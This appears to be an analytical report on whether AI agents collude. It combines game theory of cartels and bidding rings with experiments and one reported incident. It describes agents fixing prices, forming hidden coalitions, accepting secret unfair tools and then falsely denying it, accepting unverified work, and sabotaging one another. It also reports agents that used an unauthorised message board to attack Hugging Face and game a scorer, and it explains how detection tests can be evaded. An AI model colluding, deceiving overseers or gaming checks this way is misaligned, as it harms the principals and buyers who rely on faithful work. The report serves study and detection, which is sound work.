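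If the sellers ignored rounds in which one of them sold nothing, each would undercut the other. They therefore agree that after any such round, they will both sell at cost for a fixed number of rounds. A price war of one round is too short, because a seller gains 1 by undercutting and loses only 0.74 in the war. A seller loses 1.31 in a two-round war, so neither undercuts. Wars still start when demand occasionally vanishes. They reduce the value of the agreement to each seller from 9 to about 7.7, and would reduce it to 4.7 if they lasted forever.

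In this equilibrium, both sellers fight a price war even though they know that no one has cheated, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't. An outsider who sees prices collapse therefore can't conclude that the cartel has broken up or that a member has cheated.

### Paying for honesty with future business

Sellers that find it too risky to exchange money can take turns making sales, but then the seller with the higher cost often makes the sale. Athey and Bagwell (1999), in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, found that sellers can do better by promising a larger future market share to a seller that gives up sales now.

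Suppose a buyer pays up to 1 in each round, and two sellers each draw a new cost every round, either 0 or 0.6 with equal probability. If the sellers always charge 1 and share the sale, each earns 0.35 on average. If the seller with the lower cost makes the whole sale at that price, and they share it only when their costs are equal, each earns 0.425. But this requires honest cost reports, and a seller with a cost of 0.6 can gain by claiming a cost of 0. It then gets half the sale instead of none if the other seller reports 0, or all of it instead of half if the other reports 0.6. Either way, it gains half a sale, worth ½ × 0.4 = 0.2.

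The sellers can remove this temptation with a favour. When A reports a high cost and B a low one, B makes the sale, but A later gets more than half of a sale in some round when their costs are equal. This wastes nothing, since either seller can supply that sale at the same cost. The favour has to be worth at least 0.2, or a high-cost seller would still lie, and at most 0.5, or a low-cost seller would claim a high cost to collect it. A favour still owed to A changes what both sellers could gain by lying in the next round, so they have to manage their favours carefully. Athey and Bagwell proved that, with a limited number of possible costs, sufficiently patient firms can reach the highest possible joint profit in this way.

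The favours work because today's high-cost seller may have a low cost tomorrow. Athey and Bagwell (2008) show in *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks* that if firms' costs never change, then under common assumptions patient firms do best by charging the same price and sharing the market equally, whatever their costs. A firm that admitted a permanently high cost would give up business in every later round, and the others could compensate it only by letting it produce despite being less efficient. An AI agent's objective is probably closer to a permanent cost than to one that changes every round. Future favours may therefore help colluding agents share out work according to their current costs, but do little to make an agent admit an objective it would rather hide.

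#### What communication adds

*Efficient Collusion in Repeated Auctions with Communication* (Aoyagi, 2002) extended the idea to bidders whose values may be correlated or depend on what the others know. Before each auction, every bidder reports its information to a "centre", which tells the one with the highest value to bid the reserve price and the others to stay out. Every bidder would exaggerate under this rule alone, so the centre sometimes switches to rules under which only some of the bidders can win, and the reports determine who benefits from the switch. With two bidders, whatever one gains the other must lose, which limits the rewards for honesty. But with three or more, the centre can reward one bidder for its report at the expense of another whose report played no part. Under fairly weak conditions, patient bidders can then come close to the highest joint profit.

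The centre only turns reports into instructions, so any program that all the bidders can communicate with could serve as the centre. Aoyagi notes that the result also holds if the bidders announce their information to each other directly.

Bidders usually earn less from colluding when they cannot exchange messages. Hendricks and colleagues describe a model by Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn in which the seller announces the winner but not the bids. Bidders can do better than taking turns by giving recent winners a lower chance of winning again, but they cannot reach the highest joint profit. In a related model by Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, if bids are public and all bidders follow the same rule, any scheme in which bids reveal costs earns no more than competition, so the bidders do best by all bidding the same amount.

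Actions can partly replace messages. Escobar and Llanes (2016), in *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, consider two firms, one of which occasionally becomes much more efficient and should then serve the market alone. Only that firm knows when this happens, and it can reveal the change only by cutting its price. If the other firm always retaliated, the cartel would lose the benefit of the lower cost, but if it never did, the first firm would cut its price all the time. In the near-optimal arrangement, the second firm counts the price cuts and retaliates only when there have been too many. With more realistic demand than Athey and Bagwell assumed, the firms still earn less than they could by talking, however patient they are.

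### Doubt that sustains cooperation

In the cases so far, doubt about another agent's type made collusion harder, but a different kind of doubt can make it possible. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed this in 1982 for a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times.

The code checkers face such a game if the company hires them for a fixed number of rounds. As before, each earns 1 a round if both accept everything and 0.6 if both check honestly. If one flags errors while the other accepts them, the first earns 1.1 on average and the second earns 0.5. If each is certain the other is self-serving, the collusion never starts, by the same backward reasoning as in the chain-store paradox.

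Now suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is *loyal*, meaning that B accepts everything until A flags something and flags every error from then on. With N rounds left, A can flag now, which earns it at most 0.5 more than honest checking over the remaining rounds. Or it can accept errors until B flags one, which gains A 0.4 a round if B is loyal and loses it at most 0.1 if B isn't. Accepting is better if

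0.05 × 0.4N − 0.95 × 0.1 > 0.5, which holds when N is at least 30.

A therefore keeps colluding as long as at least 30 rounds remain. A self-serving B can work this out, so it imitates a loyal agent to keep A colluding. In a job of 1,000 rounds, they collude for at least the first 970. If the chance that B is loyal is only 1%, they may stop up to 150 rounds before the end, but that limit does not grow with the length of the job.

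A fixed end date therefore gives the company little protection on long jobs. A is less likely to collude if it thinks B might be faithful and report it, and more likely to if it thinks B might stick to a collusive agreement. The second possibility is realistic for language models. In the experiments by Buscemi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 agents with selfish instructions often cooperated even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

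### Pricing agents that see only prices

The first widely noted experiments on algorithmic collusion used simpler programs than language models. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that identical Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, can learn to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. Fish and colleagues found the same for language models in work first released in 2024. The agents in these studies were mostly alike. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues suggests that this similarity matters, since algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

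Keppo and colleagues tested sellers that differed from one another. Each seller had a cost of $1 per unit and set a price in each round. It saw its own sales and profit and, in most conditions, its rivals' past prices, but it did not know how demand depended on prices and could not send messages. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47, and the price that maximised their joint profit was $1.92. Most experiments used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

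The researchers told each agent how much to value future profit. "Patient" agents valued each round's profit at 0.95 of the previous round's, and "myopic" agents cared only about the current round. An agent could learn about its rival's patience only from the rival's prices, so each agent's objective was private. The researchers repeated the main tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs per condition, and in some of them told it to avoid collusion without explaining how. The table shows average prices relative to the competitive price.

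| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini told to avoid collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% | −29% |
| Both myopic | about 0% | −29% | −30% |
| One patient, one myopic | +10% | +36% | −28% |
| One cannot see the other's prices | +7% | +42% | −2% |

The DeepSeek results fit the theory well when the two sellers are alike. When they differ in patience, collusion should fail completely under the researchers' model, because a myopic seller has no reason not to undercut. But the remaining 10% may not all be collusion. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the myopic one about $1.60. Under the experiment's demand function, the most profitable single-round response to $1.65 is about $1.55, since a rival's high price makes charging more worthwhile. So ordinary self-interest accounts for more than half of the myopic agent's mark-up over the competitive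 price.

Differences in patience may also offer less protection against collusion when sellers can talk. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* analyses firms that sell identical products and can agree to divide the market unequally. Such firms can collude if and only if their average discount factor exceeds (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of firms. For two firms the threshold is ½, so a pair with discount factors of 0.95 and 0 falls just short. If the impatient firm's discount factor were 0.1, the patient firm could keep it in the cartel by giving it a larger share of the market.

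In the runs where only one seller could see the other's prices, the theory implies that the better-informed seller should be the one to cheat. This happened in the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail. The seller without price data settled at $1.60. The better-informed seller first tried a higher price, got no response and then undercut to $1.55.

GPT-5-mini's patient pairs charged $2.31 on average, well above the $1.92 that would have earned them the most. If both sellers charged that average, each would earn only about 7% more than in competition, compared with about 47% more for the patient DeepSeek pairs. Buyers paid far more while sellers gained little, so the price level is a poor measure of how well agents collude.

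The instruction to avoid collusion worked, but in three of the four conditions it drove prices down almost to cost, leaving the sellers with hardly any profit. A firm would have little reason to give its agent that instruction, and outsiders could not easily check whether it had done so.

#### More sellers and different models

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient DeepSeek sellers. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, and conclude that competition among more agents breaks up collusion. However, they measured all three against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand function, the competitive price is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Against these prices, the mark-ups are about 46%, 23% and 15%.

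Collusion still weakened beyond three sellers, but five sellers charged clearly more than the competitive price even though they never settled on a stable price. The figure for five may be too low, because the researchers used the lowest price in the final round for runs that did not settle. Three sellers averaged $2.00, exactly the price that maximises their joint profit, but this is also a round number that a language model might choose for other reasons.

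Pairing a DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning program kept prices from settling. They ended 2% above the competitive level when the program had stopped learning and 8% above it when the program was still learning. The researchers attribute this to the program not responding when the language model held its price steady to invite cooperation. Two language models of different sizes, with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters, still settled at a price 21% above the competitive level, although they took 458 rounds compared with 195 for two large models. A buyer hoping to prevent collusion by using different agents therefore needs agents that work in different ways, and two sizes of the same model may not be different enough.

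All the sellers had the same known cost, so these experiments do not test whether agents can divide business when their costs are private. The models also date from 2025, and the DeepSeek version was small even for that year. GPT-5-mini kept much higher prices than DeepSeek when its sellers differed, which is some reason to doubt that such differences will hinder collusion among more capable agents.

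### Trading agents that can talk

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, a 2025 study by Agrawal and colleagues, had language models act as sellers in a market where buyers and sellers both post offers. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other directly, and some models colluded more readily than others.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, describes an experiment in which the traders had private values and costs. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. They submitted sealed offers, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its two offers. The instructions told each agent to maximise its total profit and explained how to send messages. They said that agents could stay silent and did not suggest coordinating.

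With every model tested, sellers proposed fixing prices in at least some games. Some suggested minimum prices, and others suggested taking turns to win, as members of real bidding rings do. OpenAI's o3 read the records and scored the traders' conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. It was 51% for o3 itself, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.

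These scores show that the models readily propose collusion, but not that they can sustain it. A seller that proposes a minimum price may get a high score even if the other sellers ignore the proposal or the seller itself undercuts them. Each agent was told in its instructions that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled the risk checks, which may have encouraged the proposals.

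When the experimenters blocked messages between traders on the same side of the market, some sellers arranged trades with individual buyers instead. One Claude Opus 4 seller repeatedly confirmed an arrangement in which it asked for 40 and its buyer bid 64, so that they traded at 52. The judge scored this 9 out of 10. But buyers and sellers normally agree on prices in a market, and whether such an arrangement harms anyone depends on whether it shuts out traders with better offers.

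Some sellers mentioned their costs when they proposed a price. A DeepSeek-V3 agent, for example, gave its cost as 42 and suggested coordinating. Such a statement would be suspect in a bidding ring, since members gain by misreporting. Language models may be more forthcoming than the theory assumes. The advisers studied by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, for instance, revealed far more than they had to. If colluding agents report their costs honestly without being rewarded, they will not need side payments or future favours to decide who should make each sale, but they will still have to stop one another from undercutting the agreed price.

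## Do language-model agents form coalitions inside a shared task?

Experiments from 2026 and one large incident show that language-model agents sometimes form coalitions inside a shared task. Such coalitions are less expected than collusion among sellers or bidders, which compete by design, because agents working on one job for one principal are supposed to share the principal's objective. But in most of the observed cases the agents had the same instructions or the same rewards, and often the same underlying model. That makes collusion easy, because an agent has little need to guess its partner's objective.

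### A hidden goal mixed into the shared one

Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum, first released in February 2026 and later revised, to measure how far a group of agents departs from the task it shares with other agents. In one of its three tasks, agents acting for software engineers divide up tickets. Each agent privately knows its engineer's skills and free hours, and so how much effort each ticket would take. The agents discuss how to divide the work, then each claims one ticket or none. The team gains points for every ticket claimed, more for urgent ones, and loses points for effort and duplicate claims. In the second task, agents schedule meetings. In the third, hospital departments schedule patients and share supplies. Because the score is a formula, the researchers can calculate how well the team could have done and what any agent would have earned from a different choice.

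A coalition has a second, hidden objective, such as its own members' combined points. If Fₙ(x) is the team's score for an outcome x and F_c(x) is the coalition's, a member acts as if it were maximising

(1 − λ) × Fₙ(x) + λ × F_c(x).

At λ = 0 a coalition counts only the team's payoff, and at λ = 1 only its own. Suppose it can bring about either an outcome worth 10 to the team and 4 to itself, or one worth 8 to the team and 7 to itself. It values the first at 10 − 6λ and the second at 8 − λ, so it prefers the second once λ exceeds 0.4.

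Language models do not use λ in their calculations. The researchers set one value of λ loosely through the instructions and infer another from the agents' behaviour. If the instructions contain no hidden objective but the agents behave as if they had one, the researchers call this unprompted collusion. Here λ is part of an agent's type, and behaviour reveals it only roughly. An observer who sees the second outcome can conclude either that λ is at least 0.4 or that someone made a mistake.

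The paper's formal definition also fails to distinguish collusion from carelessness. It counts two or more agents as collusive if their choices leave the team's score at least Δ below the best or normal result. The experiments therefore compare each team with a control team and measure who benefits. An agent's *regret* is how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. *Coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members. If the two members could each have earned 1 more point and the outsiders an average of 3 more, the advantage is 2.

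A coalition can gain a large advantage without doing the team much harm. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to maximise their own points. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, while the hospitals' overall result stayed close to that of a team with no coalition. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer useful options and often failed. The principal may lose little when the supply agent is in a coalition, but it would also have trouble detecting the coalition from the overall result.

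### What a private channel changes

The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel as well as the public one. The instructions described the private channel neutrally, without suggesting collusion. The researchers tested each of 19 models on ten versions of the task, with and without the private channel. In another condition, they also told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

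Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models without any instruction to collude and in 15 with one. The first result is weak evidence that the channel had an effect. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about 32% of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. In the paper's own test of the uninstructed condition, the advantage rose by an average of 0.31 points across all models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, which is compatible with no effect.

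The messages changed more clearly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71) when agents had the channel but no instruction to collude. Yet the rating rose by a full point for only two models, compared with 15 when the agents had the instruction. On one version of the scale, a rating of 2 still means coordination that could be normal cooperation. In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, one agent tells the other which job it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates, a message that agents working faithfully could easily have written.

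The researchers also ran a larger test of GPT-4.1 mini on 50 versions of the task. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 points, a statistically significant increase, though the confidence interval starts at 0.07. They had picked this model because it showed a large effect in the first round, and they rightly call the result exploratory.

Even a solid increase would be hard to interpret, because the channel gives the pair more room to talk as well as secrecy. Two faithful agents could use the extra messages to find better-suited tickets and avoid each other's choices, which would also lower their regret. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. A further experiment could give the pair the same number of extra messages but let everyone read them. If the advantage stayed the same, secrecy would not be the cause.

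Agents told to collude often planned more than they carried out. In one ticket task, two of six Kimi K2 agents tried to collude but gained little. The researchers let the pair choose first, in case the others had been taking the good tickets, but this hardly helped. The pair still missed better choices that were available. Explicitly encouraging them to deceive and manipulate gave them a smaller advantage than simply telling them to maximise the coalition's reward. Some attempts at persuasion backfired. When the colluders claimed authority over the others or offered to trade favours, both colluders sometimes went for the same attractive ticket, and in the worst cases their regret more than doubled.

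Across the 19 models, those that sent the most suspicious messages did not gain the most. But when a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition planning to the whole team, the average advantage of GPT-5.4 mini pairs instructed to collude fell from 3.8 to 0.4.

The researchers chose the coalition members, so none of these agents had to find a partner. In the instructed condition, the researchers also told the members that they belonged to a coalition.

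### Accepting a tool described as unfair

Zeng and Rudzicz tested agents that had to choose a partner, and the partner could refuse. Four agents played one of two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge runs a higher risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans the river. Players can also freeze one another for a few turns.

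One agent was offered either a private channel or a stream of strategic hints, and was told that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it named a partner, and the tool started working only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every time. The willing models did not always pick willing partners. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and because Claude always refused, only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 5%. The game imposed no penalty for a rejected offer, so even a remote chance of acceptance was enough to meet the threshold for joining worked out earlier. The experiment shows that agents will propose collusion when rejection carries no penalty, but not how they would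 behave if a partner might report them.

#### How much the wording matters

How often the models refused depended heavily on how the offer was described. When the offer kept the private access but no longer mentioned unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Under the same neutral wording, both models accepted harmless tools in at most 37% of cases, so a general readiness to accept tools does not explain these rates. A warning that raised ethical concerns cut acceptance among the larger models to between 0 and 16%, but three of the four smallest models still accepted more than half of the offers.

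Zeng and Rudzicz later made the same offers to four newer models under the rules of Liar's Bar, with 50 trials per condition. The table shows how often each model accepted.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Hints, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
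| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models refuse unfair offers more often than most of the older ones. However, Opus 5 always accepted one of the two unfair tools but never the other, and no simple rule about fairness explains this. Mentioning an outside evaluator also affected some models. Sonnet 5 then refused everything, even when the prompt said that the evaluator could not see its decision, while the two OpenAI models still accepted every neutral offer.

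The researchers then asked models that had accepted a neutrally described secret tool whether they had done so. In 72 of 456 cases the model denied it, almost always when the questioner could not check the record. Sonnet 5 denied it every time when the record could not be checked, but it also denied accepting some fair tools. The OpenAI models made false denials only about secret tools, and Opus 5 never lied about accepting one. A principal therefore cannot rely on asking its agents whether they have formed an alliance.

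Once alliances formed, they helped their members. In Liar's Bar, played by four small open-weight models, members with the private channel cut their rate of challenges from 98% to 31%, and their scores rose from 10 to 32 points a game. About three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. The same restraint with the hints is weaker evidence of the models' own tendencies, because the hints instructed members to leave their partners alone.

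Liar's Bar rewards deception, so a model could reasonably treat the offer as a move the rules allow. Removing the statement that the offer came from the game's designer cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel from 100% to 52%, which suggests that some models do treat it this way. Acceptance rates are probably higher in the game than they would be for an agent doing real work for an employer. The effect of neutral wording would still be a problem there, because someone trying to recruit an agent has no reason to call the scheme unfair.

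### Collusion that outlasts its cause

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies two agents that check each other's code, using a task that Shi and colleagues designed earlier that year. In each round, each agent tests a piece of code, reports whether it contains a bug and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log. But logs run to thousands of characters and the agents can send only two messages of 200 characters each, so an agent can follow the rule only by rejecting. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict on the other's work is right and 10 more when the other's verdict on its own work is right. Most work is good, so accepting it usually earns points. According to Cahyono, Shi and colleagues found that both agents broke the rule at least once in 94% of runs across ten models. Sometimes the agents openly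 agreed to break it, and sometimes one agent quietly relaxed it first.

Cahyono tested what keeps agents accepting unverified work. Pairs played until both agents had done so in two rounds. Cahyono then saved the history and resumed it several times with one thing changed. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
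|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
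| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude at all, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to maintain it. Memory maintained it, though removing only part of the record usually did not stop it, and which part mattered differed between models. GPT-6-Luna stopped when it lost the past conversations, while DeepSeek continued whichever part was missing. In a small test, GPT-6-Luna agents that could remember only the last five rounds stopped accepting once the rewarded rounds had dropped out of memory.

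Simple repetition is an unlikely explanation, because pairs that had mostly followed the rule accepted almost at once when the experimenters changed it to allow summaries. Past rule-breaking, however, continued to affect how pairs behaved.

When one colluder was replaced and the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so the pair no longer colluded. But the agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion came back within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. It also came back in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. A principal that replaces one colluder but leaves the incentive in place may therefore see collusion return within a few rounds.

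This behaviour differs from the collusion between the two code checkers in the running example, which accept each other's errors because each expects the other to do the same in return. In this task, an agent earns its 10 points for accepting good work whatever its partner does, and no threat of retaliation sustains the arrangement. An agent that keeps accepting while its new partner rejects everything is therefore acting from habit, or from a belief that summaries are good enough, rather than returning a favour.

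It is also unclear whether anybody loses. Cahyono considers accepting summaries a reasonable response to a rule that nobody can follow, and regards the persistence of this practice as the problem. When the experiment lifted the limit on messages and planted faulty code, agents with a history of collusion accepted the faulty code in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. GPT-6-Luna agents also did not lie to cover for each other, which they would have done if they wanted to protect their partners. When an auditor asked them whether the complete log had arrived and warned that their partner would lose points if they said no, all of them said no, although they had accepted most of the work in the same rounds.

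The results may also depend on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, they almost stopped colluding once told that the reward had ended, with 1 collusive round in 25. That comparison rests on only five histories.

### Conflicting goals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents, unlike those above, had incompatible goals. Three copies of one Claude model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed, and each could learn about the others' objectives only from messages and from changes to the program.

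The models quickly decided that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. A hostile agent and a faithful agent with different orders would both have undone the others' changes, so the evidence did not strongly favour either explanation. An agent that considered what its own copy would do under different orders could have guessed that the others had different orders, but most did not consider this first. Being copies helps agents infer one another's types only if they know they are facing a copy and think to use that fact.

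Later models recovered better. Across 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out or with no settlement. More capable models were not consistently less aggressive, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before reaching a truce. In many of the successful runs, agents apologised, explained their instructions and asked for a human to decide.

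Agents can also settle a dispute at the expense of some of the people they work for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned the tasks their users had given them without asking the users. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for a criterion that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Whether this is collusion or sensible cooperation depends on the baseline, and a user who would have accepted a fair contest might not mind.

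Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers that all wanted profit and had the same wholesale cost. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. The same family of models colluded almost immediately in this game but fought when their goals clashed. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, but sharing a model does not seem to be enough for agents to form a coalition when their orders are incompatible.

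### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of coordination among AI agents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, according to the most detailed independent account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

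Many of the agents had received impossible tasks. They looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not set up such a check, so much of this effort was unnecessary.

The agents began cooperating without first sounding each other out. The first message on the main board openly asked for ideas, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. Agents that discovered the board often expressed delight, with one writing, "We've found other agents!" They generally saw the others as potential helpers. One remarked that hundreds of agents might be running in parallel, some on its own task, and that it should make use of this. Another, on an earlier board, observed that agents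 with different tasks were trying to help one another.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others useful information. These agents resembled the loyal type in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the mere possibility that a player is loyal can sustain collusion. However, the agents recruiting for these experiments often looked for others with little budget left, and told at least one recruit that its score was already lost. An agent in that position gives up very little by helping.

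#### Who stayed out

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. At most about 50 did not join quickly, and some of those may have been busy with other projects or joined later, so the number that refused on principle is probably smaller.

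OpenAI opened its first security investigation on 5 July, before the attack, after the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. No warning from an agent prompted this investigation either. This is a poor sign for any plan that relies on faithful agents to report the others, although these agents had no instructions to act as monitors.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They warn that it often adopted the agents' perspective, so it may have described their reasoning too charitably and made their coordination look more impressive than it was.

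#### One model and one kind of task

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. All or nearly all were working on the same benchmark. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and some may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The agents therefore faced almost none of the obstacles that make collusion difficult in theory. Each could be fairly sure of the others' objective because it had the same one. A trick that fooled the scorer would have helped every agent that used it, so they had nothing to divide and no reason to undercut one another.

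The incident is strong evidence that similar agents with a common goal can find each other and cooperate on a large scale, against the clear wishes of the company that runs them. It is much weaker evidence about agents with different objectives. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards during incidents, but a board shows only that agents want to communicate. If two agents want different things, each must still work out whether the other would gain from a deal and keep to it. The closest test so far is Anthropic's conversion task, in which no deal could give all three agents what they had been told to achieve. A test with agents from different developers, whose private goals differ but leave room for a deal, would be closer to the problem that companies will face when their agents deal with unfamiliar ones.

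## Can an observer who does not know the agents' objectives detect collusion?

Suppose the company finds that A and B accepted nearly all of each other's faulty code last month. They may have agreed to do so, each may have decided separately that checking was not worth the effort, or, if they are copies of one model, both may miss the same errors. Economists call this an identification problem. All three explanations predict the same verdicts, so a longer log would not solve it. An observer can use a measure such as the regret that Nakamura and colleagues calculate to tell who gained, but not why.

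### One set of bids, two explanations

The same difficulty arises with bids. Suppose three selling agents, A, B and C, compete for a buyer's contracts, and the lowest bid wins. Each agent's bids are spread evenly between 60 and 100, independently of the others' bids. In one auction, A bids 80. A higher bid would earn A more if it won but would be less likely to win, so A's best bid depends on its cost and on which agents it has to beat.

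If A competes with both B and C, a bid of b wins with probability ((100 − b)/40)². A's expected profit, (b − cost) × ((100 − b)/40)², is highest at b = 80 when its cost is 70. If A and B form a cartel in which only the one with the lower cost bids seriously, A has to beat only C. Its expected profit is then (b − cost) × (100 − b)/40, which is highest at b = 80 when its cost is 60. The buyer can also explain any other bid by either competition and a higher cost or a cartel and a lower cost.

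Bajari and Ye (2003) proved in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* that if nothing the observer can see about the bidders' costs varies between auctions, competition produces the same bids as some cartel that leaves out at least one bidder. Knowing the bidders' costs would settle which it was. But an AI agent may also ask a high price because its owner told it to, and an outsider usually finds it harder to infer an instruction than to estimate a cost.

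### Tests that allow for private costs

An observer can learn more when visible influences on cost, such as the distance to a construction site, vary from contract to contract. Bajari and Ye derived conditions that competing bids must then meet, two of which are fairly easy to test:

- *Conditional independence*: after allowing for everything about costs that the firms all know, one firm's bid does not help to predict another's. Cartels often violate this condition because the losers submit bids for show, which depend on the winner's bid.
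- *Exchangeability*: a firm's bid depends on its rivals' costs but not on who the rivals are. Cartel members violate this condition if they compete less fiercely with one another than with outsiders.

Bajari and Ye applied both tests to road-maintenance contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. They predicted each bid from factors such as the firm's distance from the job and its spare capacity, and looked for patterns in the prediction errors. Of 23 pairs of firms that had met in at least four auctions, four failed the independence test at the 5% level, where about one would be expected to fail by chance. Three of these pairs had rarely met. The fourth had met 67 times, and when one firm bid unexpectedly high, the other tended to bid unexpectedly low (a correlation of −0.52). A different pair failed the exchangeability test. The same firm belonged to both suspicious pairs,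 and its owner had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s.

Even so, Bajari and Ye found competition far more probable than collusion. They had asked two experienced contractors what profit margins were plausible in the industry, and the collusive explanations implied much higher margins than the contractors believed possible. In the example above, this is like learning that A's cost is very unlikely to be as low as 60.

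The tests can also mistake a shared influence for collusion. Two firms that use the same subcontractor's quote will submit related bids without any agreement. Bajari and Ye at first left out how familiar each firm was with a state's regulations, and many pairs of firms failed the tests. When they described the pattern to contractors, they immediately heard about the missing factor. Collusion can also pass every test. If all firms belonged to a cartel and each bid 1.1 times its competitive bid, the industry would seem to have higher costs.

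With AI agents, a shared model could easily be the missing factor. Two copies of the same model that misread a specification in the same way will make related mistakes, so the independence test might flag almost any pair of copies. The company would need to know which model each agent runs and compare A and B with copies that have never been in contact. If A and B overlook the same errors no more often than those copies do, the shared model is enough to explain the overlap.

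The company can also run experiments that a competition authority can't. It could give A the same faulty file in two sessions, once under B's name and once under the name of an unfamiliar agent. If A flags the error 90% of the time under the unfamiliar name and 60% of the time under B's, the difficulty of the code can't explain the difference. A might still have learned to trust B because B's earlier work was good, so the company should give the unfamiliar agent an equally good record. The experiment also fails if A recognises it as a test.

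### Bids that no competitor would make

Bajari and Ye's tests assume that the firms' private costs are independent. A screen needs fewer assumptions if it looks for bids that would make no sense for a competing firm whatever it knew. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found such a pattern in Japan, where unusually few losing bids came close to the winning bid.

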